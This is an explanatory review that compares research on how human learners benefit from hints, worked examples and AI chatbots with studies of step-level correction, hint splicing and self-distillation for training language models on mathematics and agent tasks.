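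The obvious response is fading, which means giving a lot of help at first and removing it as the learner improves. Alexander Renkl and Robert Atkinson developed a version for worked examples. If the task is to solve (a + b)/c = d for a, the first example shows both steps, multiplying by c and subtracting b. The next shows only the multiplication, and the student does the subtraction. On the third problem the student does both. In 2002, Renkl, Atkinson and two colleagues compared fading with the usual method of alternating complete examples with problems the student solves in full. In one classroom experiment and two in the laboratory, fading improved results on problems similar to those in the lesson. Removing the last step first worked better than removing the first step first.

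The benefit was less clear on problems with a different structure. In a 2003 paper, Atkinson, Renkl and Mary Margaret Merrill also prompted students to name the principle behind each step they were shown. The combination produced medium to large gains on both similar and less similar problems, without taking significantly more time. Students still needed to understand the steps they saw, which removing help on a schedule did not guarantee.

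To study productive failure, Manu Kapur had ninth-graders try, without help, to invent a measure of how consistent a set of numbers is before anyone had taught them the standard deviation. They usually failed, and a teacher then explained the concept using their attempts. Other students received the explanation first and then solved problems. In a 2014 paper, Kapur reported that both groups learned the procedure equally well, but that the students who tried first understood the concept better and did better on new kinds of problems. In a second experiment, students who produced their own failed solutions learned more than students who studied other people's.

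Tanmay Sinha and Kapur pooled 53 studies in 2021 and found that students who tried to solve problems before instruction outperformed those who were taught first by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. For children in grades 2 to 5, the results favored instruction first.

Findings on productive failure and worked examples conflict less than they seem to. Students in Kapur's experiments did get a full explanation, and they got it once they knew enough about the problem to see what the explanation solved. Their failed attempts were productive because instruction followed. The pattern resembles the impasses in VanLehn and colleagues' physics sessions, and it probably has the same limit: young children, and beginners who can't make a meaningful attempt, gain less from trying first.

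### An answer-giving chatbot in high school

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of answer-giving help on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. They assigned whole classes to one of three conditions. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practiced on their own and took an exam without any aids. Each exam problem tested the same concept as a practice problem.

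The conditions differed only during practice. One group had textbooks and notes. The second also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window to OpenAI's GPT-4 with instructions to tutor students and follow their requests. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a longer prompt. Teachers supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and the prompt instructed the model to ask for the student's work, give small hints first and never reveal the full solution.

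The scores below, as shares of the maximum, add the estimated effect of each chatbot to the control group's average.

| Condition | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, which is about 5 points out of 100, or 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had almost no effect on exam scores. Students misjudged the effects of both tools. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

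GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, so it might have harmed students simply by misleading them. The first version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* tests this by comparing scores on matched practice and exam problems. Students scored lower on practice problems where the chatbot tended to make logic errors, but they did no worse on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors, which high school students should be able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much as logic errors did. Both findings suggest that students were copying answers without following the reasoning. Their most common message to GPT Base, "What is the answer?", also suggests this.

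Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had correct solutions and teachers' advice to work from, so the experiment can't show which of these two differences prevented the harm. The exam came at the end of the same session, so we also don't know how much any group would have remembered a week later. The experiment does show that a tutor can have the full solution without making students dependent. The teacher in self-distillation is in a similar position, and in both cases it matters how much of the solution reaches the learner and in what form.

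### What later experiments add

Research published in 2026 confirms that chatbots that give answers can do harm, and also shows that ordinary chatbots sometimes help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some adults a chatbot that already had the solutions to the fraction problems they were working on, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the larger of two such experiments, which analyzed 585 people, those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. The smaller experiment found a wider gap, but its rules for excluding participants probably exaggerated it. Chatbot users in the smaller experiment also skipped more of the final problems, which suggests that they had become less willing to persist, but the larger experiment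 found no significant difference in skipping overall.

The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for answers. In the larger experiment, 61% of the chatbot group said they had mainly used it this way, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the chatbot. Those who had it and chose not to use it solved 89%, well above the control group, although they can hardly have learned anything from it. The groups had similar scores on an easy pretest, but they probably differed in ability or motivation in ways the pretest didn't capture.

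*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a benefit from access to AI. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students in half of the computer labs were allowed to use AI tools. They scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the other students on a test taken immediately afterward without help, and 0.21 higher a week later, although the later difference was only marginally significant.

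The two studies may disagree because people used the chatbot differently. Contractor and Reyes read the conversation logs and found that 61% of the students who used AI used it only to support their own work, mainly by asking for explanations. Only 9% had it do the work for them. Graders rated these students' essays 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but a week later, writing without AI, the students did slightly worse than the control group. The tasks also differed. An explanation of gene editing teaches a student something new, but being given the answer to a fraction problem takes away a chance to practice.

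Experiments that assign people to a way of using AI avoid self-selection. Contractor and Reyes identified six such experiments, which gave everyone the same tool and steered some learners away from having it do the work. In four of them, steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the Bastani experiment, the gap between the two chatbots was 0.18. In the two experiments without a gain, a specially designed tutor taught no more than ordinary ChatGPT, and written advice reduced how often learners pasted in questions but did not raise exam scores. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 experiments by other researchers on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests taken without help. Harm from AI assistance is therefore possible but not the usual result.

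The effects of AI help may be worse in ordinary classroom use than in experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform from the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned. The study is observational, and it compares problems that a chatbot could easily answer with problems that it couldn't, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Contractor and Reyes held study time roughly constant, so their experiment could not detect harm from students finishing early.

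Other trials tested AI designed for teaching. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. Both kinds of tutor saw the student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the second. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains from tools that instructors built for their own courses. In 19 classes, the tools guided students' reasoning without giving away the answer. Other classes used tools that explained concepts or revealed worked answers on request, so the overall gain does not isolate the effect of withholding answers.

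*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a Tennessee experiment that shows in more detail what happens after a mistake. More than 6,000 middle-school students used a mathematics platform with videos, practice problems and worked solutions, and some also had an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers. Separately, some students had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. This mastery rule made copying less useful, because a student who got past one question with help still had to solve the next.

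Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and finished fewer questions, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right, especially under the mastery rule. On a test a week later, students with both the tutor and the rule scored about 3 percentage points higher than students with the rule alone on the first type of problem they had practiced. This gain was marginally significant and about as large as the effect of practicing the topic at all. Students with both did no better on the corresponding problem from a topic they hadn't practiced. The mastery rule alone did not clearly improve learning, even though students under it practiced more and reached three correct answers in a row more often.

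Adjusting the difficulty may also help. Angel Chung, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment in a high school Python course where every student had the same AI tutor, but only some received problems in an order adapted to their progress. These students scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam than the others, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn*.

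### Predictions for language models

These findings lead to predictions about step-level correction, which can be tested by measuring accuracy on new problems without the hint. Scores during training would not be enough, since students using GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores without learning more. The predictions about the content of corrections and the learner's skill have the strongest evidence. The prediction about the amount of correction is the least certain, because the studies of feedback frequency were so small.

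| Aspect of help | Finding in people | Prediction for models |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Less frequent feedback has no reliable benefit, but fading worked examples improves results on similar problems. | Correcting fewer turns will not by itself reduce hint dependence. Phasing hints out during training will work better than keeping them to the end. |
| Content | Help that gives answers can lower later scores, and hints mostly avoid the harm. | A teacher with a short hint will produce better transfer than a teacher with a full solution, even if the full solution gives higher scores during training. |
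| Timing | Older students usually learn more when they try a problem before instruction, and more from their own failures than from other people's. | Correcting a model's own failed attempts will work better than training it on solutions before it has tried, or on another model's failures. |
| Learner skill | Detailed help benefits beginners and can hinder people who know the method. | Full solutions will help a model that rarely solves such problems, and will help less or do harm once it often solves them. |

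## The case that targeted correction teaches models to reason

In a long attempt, a model may write dozens of sound steps, make one mistake and build on it until it reaches a wrong answer. An outcome reward then discourages the sound steps along with the mistake and doesn't show the model a better step. The argument for targeted correction is that correcting the first mistake leaves the sound steps alone and shows the model a step from which it could have succeeded. If the model later takes better steps at similar points in new problems without correction, training has improved its reasoning.

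### Where long attempts fail

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first error in a small model's failed attempts at mathematics problems. More than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step, so most failed attempts began with a long run of correct steps. Outcome rewards were of little use on the hard problems the researchers chose for training, because at the start the model failed every attempt in more than 80% of groups of attempts, and the model learns nothing from such groups under GRPO.

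Whether a model solves a problem can depend on a few tokens. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a stronger reasoning model replaced a weaker model's choices at the few tokens where their predictions differed most. These changes closed a disproportionate share of the performance gap between the two models. But the weaker model's weights stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to make those choices itself.

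For agents, a short proof supports focusing on a single step. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) considers web tasks that can be completed from the starting point, have a fixed step limit, and give predictable results for each action. Once an action makes success impossible, no later action can make it possible again, so every failed run has exactly one step at which the agent lost its last chance. The argument carries over poorly to written mathematics, where a solver can notice a mistake and withdraw it at any point before running out of room. Yang and colleagues count an error only if the attempt never recovers from it.

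### Replacing one step

In Intervention Training (InT), a model repairs its own failed attempts. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

1. The model attempts a problem and gets it wrong.
2. The same model receives the failed attempt and a reference solution, and checks the attempt step by step.
3. It identifies the first serious error and writes one replacement step, in the voice of the solver and without the final answer.
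4. The model continues from the sound steps plus the replacement. The researchers keep the repair if at least one of 32 continuations reaches the right answer.
5. They train the model to reproduce the sound steps and the replacement word for word, and leave out the continuation.
6. They then run ordinary reinforcement learning with outcome rewards.

A model can do this for problems it can't solve because comparing an attempt with a known solution is easier than finding a solution. Unlike the student in self-distillation, the model trains directly on the text of the help.

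One published example concerns an infinite sequence of whole numbers that never settles into a repeating cycle. The task is to find the smallest number of different blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms that such a sequence can have. The model wrongly assumed that a sequence with finitely many blocks must eventually repeat, and answered "infinity." The replacement step is a suggestion to try sequences made only of 0s and 1s, such as the Fibonacci word, which never settles into a cycle and has exactly *k* + 1 different blocks of length *k*.

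This is the idea the attempt was missing, but it also nearly gives away the answer, 2,025 + 1 = 2,026. The automatic leak check passed the step because it looked only for the exact answer. Training also scores only the final answer, so a continuation can succeed without proving that no other sequence has fewer blocks.

Before any training, Yang and colleagues tested the replacement steps on 334 problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts.

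| Where the model continued from | Problems solved at least once | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.098% |
| The sound steps | 31 | 0.073% |
| The sound steps and the original error | 29 | 0.071% |
| The sound steps and the replacement | 80 | 1.56% |

The replacement raised the success rate about 22-fold over continuing from the error, but the size of this increase is uncertain because the published figures don't fit the stated 32 attempts per problem. Continuing from the error solved 29 of 334 problems at least once. With 32 attempts per problem, that would require a success rate of at least 0.27%, and the increase could be less than sixfold. The figures would fit 128 attempts per problem.

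Removing the error and continuing from the correct steps before it raised the number of problems solved only from 29 to 31, and the model solved more than that when it started over. An opening without errors may still not lead to a solution, so the new idea in the replacement is what helped here. Finding the error mattered more in an earlier experiment with a different 1.7-billion-parameter model, in which Gemini located the errors. That model solved 98 of 235 problems when it started over, 120 when it continued from the correct steps, and 145 when Gemini's replacement was added to those steps.

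The reference solution was an important source of these ideas, since replacements that the 4-billion-parameter model wrote without one reached only 47 of the 334 problems.

### What the model learned from the repairs

Training on the whole repaired solution worked much worse than stopping at the replacement. A model trained on the sound steps and the replacement solved 202 of 235 hard problems at least once, compared with 111 when the training text also included the successful continuation. Yang and colleagues think that copying a finished solution narrows the range of approaches the model tries later. Leaving out the sound steps reduced the total from 202 to 162, perhaps because the model then took other routes on which the replacement made no sense.

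Two measurements suggest the model learned something it could use on new problems. First, its pass@k rose at every value of *k* from 16 to 1,024, on both the training problems and 32 test problems. Training therefore widened the range of problems it could solve, at least before reinforcement learning began. Second, the model assigned higher probability to suitable replacement steps on test problems, without seeing the reference solutions.

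The second result is more direct evidence that the model learned to correct a line of reasoning, but style could explain part of it. The replacements are phrased similarly, often suggesting that the solver consider a particular case, and the measurement averages over every token. Comparing useful replacements with useless ones in the same style would show how much of the increase came from mathematical content.

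After reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues tested the models on four sets of competition problems. The first two columns below show average accuracy, and the last two show pass@8.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, November 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 41.6% | 26.2% | 20.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 23.5% | 46.5% | 35.2% | 22.7% |
| Copying reference solutions first | 11.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% |
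| Copying the model's full rewrites first | 15.5% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| InT first | 25.6% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 28.2% |

The headline result is a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Reinforcement learning alone produced almost 12 of those points, and InT added about 2. The test used only 40 problems, and the rest of the benchmark was in the pool of possible training problems. Across the four tests, InT's average advantage over reinforcement learning alone is 3 points. The published average is 5.5 points because it includes scores on the training problems. The results have no confidence intervals, so an advantage of 2 or 3 points could partly be due to chance.

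InT's advantage over the two copying methods is much larger, even though all three used reference solutions. Copying those solutions left the model scoring well below where it started on HMMT, a student competition, even after reinforcement learning. So how a trainer uses a solution matters a great deal.

InT may do better in this comparison because it teaches more or because it does less damage. A replacement step usually has fewer than 200 tokens, while a full attempt averages nearly 7,000, so most of the text that InT trains on is the model's own writing. Training on that text changes the model less than training on a solution in someone else's style. InT's gain over reinforcement learning alone can't come only from avoiding damage, but that gain is the smaller of the two.

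### Repairing a solution as a model writes it

InT needs problems whose answers a computer can check. A proof has no such answer, and a weak model may never write a correct proof for reinforcement learning to reward. SPLICE, the method in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, deals with this by repairing solutions before training begins. A 30-billion-parameter thinking model, called the demonstrator, writes solutions, and a tutor model from Google's Gemini 2.5 family checks them against a reference solution. A 4-billion-parameter student then trains on the results.

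The tutor first breaks the reference solution into small steps. When the demonstrator finishes a solution, the tutor checks it five times, and SPLICE accepts it only if all five checks agree. Otherwise, the tutor finds the last paragraph of reasoning that made progress and deletes everything after it. It then inserts a hint about the first step that is missing or wrong, and the demonstrator resumes from there. The final trace contains the useful work, the hint and the reasoning that followed it, with no sign of the failed continuation.

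The hint has one of five levels of detail. The made-up examples below are for a proof that a² + b² is at least 2ab.

| Level | What the hint gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The next goal | Compare the two sides. |
| 1 | The claim to establish | Show that a² + b² − 2ab is never negative. |
| 2 | A method | Try writing that expression as a square. |
| 3 | An outline of the argument | Write the difference as a square, use the fact that squares are never negative, and conclude. |
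| 4 | The step itself | a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)² ≥ 0. |

Hints start at the lower levels. The level rises by one if the demonstrator gets no further than its best previous attempt and falls by one if it gets further. A Cognitive Tutor's hints escalate in much the same way. The demonstrator often ignored the hints, so the researchers rewrote them to sound like its own thoughts. They also prevented it from ending its reasoning or writing words such as "wait" and "but" for 200 tokens after each hint.

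SPLICE produced accepted solutions to 2,130 of 2,500 problems. The demonstrator solved 768 of these without hints and 1,362 with them. The researchers then trained copies of the same student on different sets of traces. They tested the copies without a tutor on 90 AIME problems and 45 olympiad proof problems, with 32 attempts at each proof, or 1,440 proof attempts in total.

| Training traces | AIME accuracy | Average proof score, out of 7 | Proofs scoring 6 or more | Proof attempts that ended on their own |
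|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, right or wrong | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 | 1,268 |
| Correct without hints | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 | 827 |
| All SPLICE traces | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 | 843 |
| SPLICE without defective traces | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 | 820 |
| Also without excessive hinting | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 | 927 |

The main comparison is between unedited traces and SPLICE without defective traces, such as those damaged by an automatic shortening step. The 95% confidence interval is 1.0 to 6.9 points for the AIME gain and 0.09 to 0.27 for the gain in proof score. Both gains are probably real, but the student remained weak at proofs, with fewer than 3% of its attempts scoring 6 or more.

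Training only on the demonstrator's unaided successes tests whether SPLICE works simply by discarding bad solutions. This training did not improve AIME accuracy, and SPLICE without defective traces scored 4.6 points higher. Its advantage on proofs was 0.11 points, with an interval that just includes zero. But SPLICE supplied more than twice as many traces, covering problems the demonstrator couldn't solve alone, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of hints from that of more and harder examples. The tutor was also stronger than both other models, so some of the gain could come from its knowledge.

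The student's own writing gives more specific evidence of what it learned. It wrote unprompted hint-like passages in 30.5% of proof attempts and 22.2% of AIME attempts, while students trained without hints wrote none. Just after these passages, training raised the number of points where the student was highly uncertain about what to write next from 17 to 35 per thousand tokens. In ordinary text, the number fell from about 8 to 4. The student seems to have learned to pause at difficult points and consider several ways forward. It also found the tutor's actual hints much less predictable than its own, so it was not simply reciting them.

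This is the kind of habit that targeted correction should produce, but it is unclear how much it contributes to the scores. Attempts with such passages scored about half a point higher on average, mostly because the student wrote them on problems it had some chance of solving. Among attempts at the same problem, the difference was only 0.16 points. The researchers have not run a better test, which would keep the hints in the traces but not train the student to predict them. If the gains remained, they would come from the repaired solutions, not from learning to write hints.

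Training on traces with too much help made the student less likely to finish its proofs. In 238 traces, the tutor had reached the highest hint level without getting the demonstrator to make progress. Removing most of these traces hardly changed the best scores, but it raised the number of proof attempts that ended on their own from 820 to 927, and fewer of the rest fell into repetition. The student still finished less often than one trained on unedited traces. Hints can't fully explain this, since the student trained on unaided successes also had trouble finishing, often because it wrote a stray marker for a tool call.

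### Corrections from tests, tools and critics

Corrections can also come from running a model's program and reporting what went wrong. Hübotter and colleagues gave these reports to the teacher in their self-distillation method, SDPO. On 131 programming-contest problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. When the corrections were averaged into one number per attempt, SDPO still beat GRPO but by less, so the model benefited both from the feedback and from applying it to particular tokens. SDPO's advantage grew with model size, and one older model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO, possibly because a weak model can't interpret feedback well enough to improve from its own corrections.

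The coding result is weak evidence of better reasoning, however, because training and evaluation used the same 131 problems with different tests. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) trained on half the problems and evaluated on the other half. SDPO's gains carried over to new tests of the training problems, but not to new problems. Hübotter and colleagues did evaluate on new questions in their experiments on science and tool use, where SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. In those experiments, the teacher saw one of the model's own successful attempts at the question, but no description of a particular mistake.

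Yeo and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer with HINT-SD, which trains agents by correcting selected turns. On BFCL v3, they used separate tasks for training and testing, and correcting selected turns far outperformed correcting the whole attempt. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, correcting the whole attempt raised success from 6.0% to 9.7%, while correcting up to three turns raised it to 18.5%. Correcting only the first bad turn achieved most of this gain, reaching 16.5%. On BFCL v3 it reached 36.3%, compared with 41.9% for up to three turns. The first error therefore seems the most valuable to correct, though later ones still matter. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) makes use of this by repairing one failure after another until the whole trace follows its instructions.

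The agents may have learned more about using tools than about reasoning. Of the turns that HINT-SD selected on BFCL v3, another model classified 58% as involving an explicit failure to carry out an action and 33% as involving reasoning or keeping track of the situation. In an example from AppWorld, the agent searched for a playlist without including its access token. An agent that learns this rule about the software will succeed more often, even on new tasks, without necessarily reasoning better.

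*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied critiques of whole attempts. An 8-billion-parameter model attempted a problem, a model about thirty times larger criticized the attempt, and the smaller model tried again. The researchers then used the second attempt to train the smaller model's response to the original problem without the critique. Their main comparison scored only first attempts, made without feedback.

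On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which the solver works out who is lying, accuracy rose from 6% to 37% with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 80% with this method. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 38% to 53% with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 55% with this method. The method added much less in mathematics, where the training and test problems came from different sources, than on puzzles like those the model had trained on.

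Two of their comparisons help explain the puzzle result. When the researchers rewarded both attempts but did not use the second to train the first, the first attempt improved no more on most tasks than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model needed training that linked the correction to its unaided response. The method also did worse when they replaced the critique with a verdict of correct or incorrect, so the content of the critique mattered. Yu and Gorlla found no such advantage for specific critiques in a small experiment. The much larger critic may have supplied knowledge the learner lacked.

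### From better scores to better reasoning

InT and SPLICE both exclude problems that the model could not solve even with their corrections. Yang and colleagues started with about 4,500 hard problems and kept the 1,076 where the model could reach the answer after a single replacement step. SPLICE excluded 370 problems because the demonstrator failed even with the highest level of hint. This selection makes sense for training, and it fits the finding that human learners benefit most from correction when they already have most of the relevant knowledge. But it also means that InT's results mainly concern problems where the model needed one new idea, and provide little evidence about problems that require several.

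The selection also put ordinary reinforcement learning at a disadvantage. The problems were chosen largely because the model had failed them in 64 or 128 attempts, while trainers would normally include easier ones that provide some reward. In their earlier experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues used a mixture of 1,216 easier and harder problems for reinforcement learning and only 64 hard ones for InT. InT still did better on new hard problems, with a pass@8 of 23.6% against 15.9%. This is some of the best evidence for the method, though Gemini wrote the replacement steps and may have passed on some of its own ability.

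The main experiments all trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and both InT and SPLICE focused on competition mathematics. *EDIT* (2026) tested InT outside mathematics, on grading biology answers against a set of rules. On a measure of how far the grades departed from the rules, the untrained model averaged 0.412, GRPO reduced this to 0.402, and training on InT's repaired steps reduced it to 0.312. Reinforcement learning afterward raised the average to 0.325, and in one group of conditions the model did worse than before any training. Repairing a step can therefore help outside mathematics, but the full InT procedure may not carry over.

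Two comparisons would make the case for InT much stronger. Yang and colleagues did not test it against a process reward model, which scores each step and is the most obvious alternative for assigning credit within an attempt. They considered training one too expensive and said no high-quality version existed for their models. They also did not train a model on the same sound steps followed by a fluent but useless step in place of the correction. If that training produced similar gains, the benefit would come from practicing sound openings or from the style of the replacements. If it did not, there would be much better reason to think the model had learned from the content of the corrections.

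## The case that it teaches dependence on missing help

A teacher model with the solution in its context does not need to express uncertainty, check steps or backtrack. Critics of self-distillation argue that a student trained to match this teacher learns to sound equally confident without having the solution, and so skips checks that would have caught its mistakes. They attribute this harm to the teacher's extra information, which supporters of step-by-step correction consider the source of its benefit.

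### The imitation gap

The problem is older than self-distillation in language models. Researchers often train robots and simulated agents with a teacher that knows more than the student will, such as one with a complete map of a building. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "imitation gap" for the resulting difference between the teacher's behavior and the student's.

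One of their examples has four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the agent can learn only by trial and error. The other three need no code. One of these, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2, and the other two each give −2. The teacher can identify the door with the reward of 2 and always opens it. The student can't tell the three doors apart, so it can best imitate the teacher by opening one of them at random, for an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. A student that learned the code would get 1 every time. Training with rewards afterward may not fix the problem, because the student would have to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance.

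Weihs and colleagues prove more generally that a student imitating as well as it can will average the teacher's actions across all the situations that look the same to the student. The teacher in the example already has the information, so it never demonstrates how to look for it by trying the code. No average of the teacher's actions includes trying the code, so the student won't try it either.

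Robert and Qader draw from this research the rule that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees. They cite a self-driving system in which one agent learned to drive given the exact layout of the scene, and a second agent learned to imitate it from camera images. This worked because the images contained what the second agent needed. Mathematics is a less clear case. The problem statement determines the answer, so in principle the student has all the information. But the student has to do a lot of work to derive the answer, and a teacher with the solution can skip that work.

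### Why words of doubt lose probability

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, show how this affects individual words. When training reduces the reverse KL divergence, each token the student writes gets a score:

score = ln(probability with the solution in context / probability without it)

This quantity is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the solution. It is positive if seeing the solution makes the token more likely and negative if less likely. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive values and lowers that of tokens with negative ones.

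Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a student partway through a problem gives "Wait" a probability of 0.20, and the teacher gives it 0.02. The score is ln(0.02/0.20) ≈ −2.3. If the student gives "Therefore" 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.60, its score is about +0.7. The score for "Wait" is the same whether or not the word would have led the student to find an error.

Shen and colleagues computed these scores for a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts at AIME 2025. Words such as "Given" and "holds" had high scores, while "Wait," "Maybe" and "Alternatively" had very low ones. The researchers also show that the other standard divergences have the same bias, so switching from reverse to forward KL would not remove it.

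If the signal points the wrong way, reversing it should help. Shen and colleagues combined outcome rewards with a reversed signal, which they switched off whenever the teacher's predictions became too certain. Across five models, average accuracy on mathematics was 2.1 to 11.5 points higher than with GRPO. Ordinary self-distillation did worse than GRPO on all five. Four of the models still scored higher at their best point during training than before it, some only slightly, while the fifth got worse. Qwen3-8B rose from 22.7% to 30.6% with self-distillation, compared with 57.4% with GRPO. In these experiments, self-distillation mostly taught the models less than they could have learned.

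The scores may also be a poor guide to success in mathematics. In *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), a teacher's scores were close to chance at telling correct attempts from incorrect ones on AIME 2025, and every version of training on those scores did worse than GRPO. The scores were better at telling them apart on biology questions, where self-distillation worked.

### Correct answers that make a model worse

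Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much being given a solution changes the way a model reasons. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model trained to write long reasoning with checks and changes of course before it answers. The researchers chose 100 problems that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts and had it answer them with four levels of guidance. They counted how many times it used ten words that often express uncertainty, including "wait," "hmm," "maybe" and "check."

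| What the model saw | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Uncertainty words per answer | Uncertainty words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model had written while seeing the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

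The solution without its trace, only about 640 tokens long, raised accuracy a great deal but hardly changed how the model wrote. The full solution cut uncertainty words by 95%, partly because the answers were shorter and partly because they used such words less often. When the researchers told the model to include as much uncertainty as possible, the count rose only from 8.8 to 31.4.

They then trained two copies of the model to reproduce 800 correct answers. One copy learned from answers the model had written on its own, and the other from answers it had written with the full solution in view.

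| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Unguided answers | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Solution-guided answers | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Both sets contained only correct answers, so the model didn't get worse by learning bad mathematics. It may have learned to stop too early, because the guided answers averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000. A third set, of short correct answers written without the solution, would help separate the effects of length and guidance.

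In self-distillation the student doesn't copy whole answers, so Kim and colleagues also tested SDPO, Hübotter and colleagues' method, on about 14,000 mathematics problems. When the teacher's context included a full solution, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 41% of its starting value for the DeepSeek model, 46% for a Qwen3 thinking model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 12% for one with 8 billion. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the reasoning trace from the teacher's solution made the drop smaller, but the DeepSeek model was still worse than before training.

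These results seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' report that self-distillation improves performance in mathematics. But in that work the student answered directly while the teacher was in thinking mode, so the student could learn from it to deliberate more. When Kim and colleagues tried this setup with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose at first and then steadily declined.

The models trained with SDPO also expressed less doubt. By GPT-5.4's count, answers contained an average of 21.4 expressions of uncertainty before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO. The DeepSeek model's predictions also became more certain, as their average entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.378 to 0.248.

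One AIME problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The model trained with SDPO worked out that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and that the digits in the top row must add up to 8. It then left out the condition on the top row, counted ten possibilities for each column, and answered 1,000. It checked only that the example in the question fit. The model trained with GRPO used both conditions, tried several more examples, and reached the correct answer, 45.

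### Whether the lost words matter

A companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), explains why writing down a doubt could help. A model can drift away from a correct solution without writing anything contradictory, so it has no visible error to react to. Writing "Wait, is that correct?" puts the doubt into the text, where it can influence what the model writes next.

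Kim and colleagues cut off failed attempts partway through and inserted a short expression of doubt that didn't say what was wrong. This rescued about 15% of the attempts. When they restarted failed attempts from 90% of the way through without such a phrase, the models almost never recovered.

Most spontaneous doubts are unnecessary, though. On average across four thinking models, only about 24% of the doubts that arose without a visible error occurred in attempts that had gone wrong. A model could therefore drop many of its checks without harm if it could distinguish the useful ones, but a teacher with the solution discourages both kinds.

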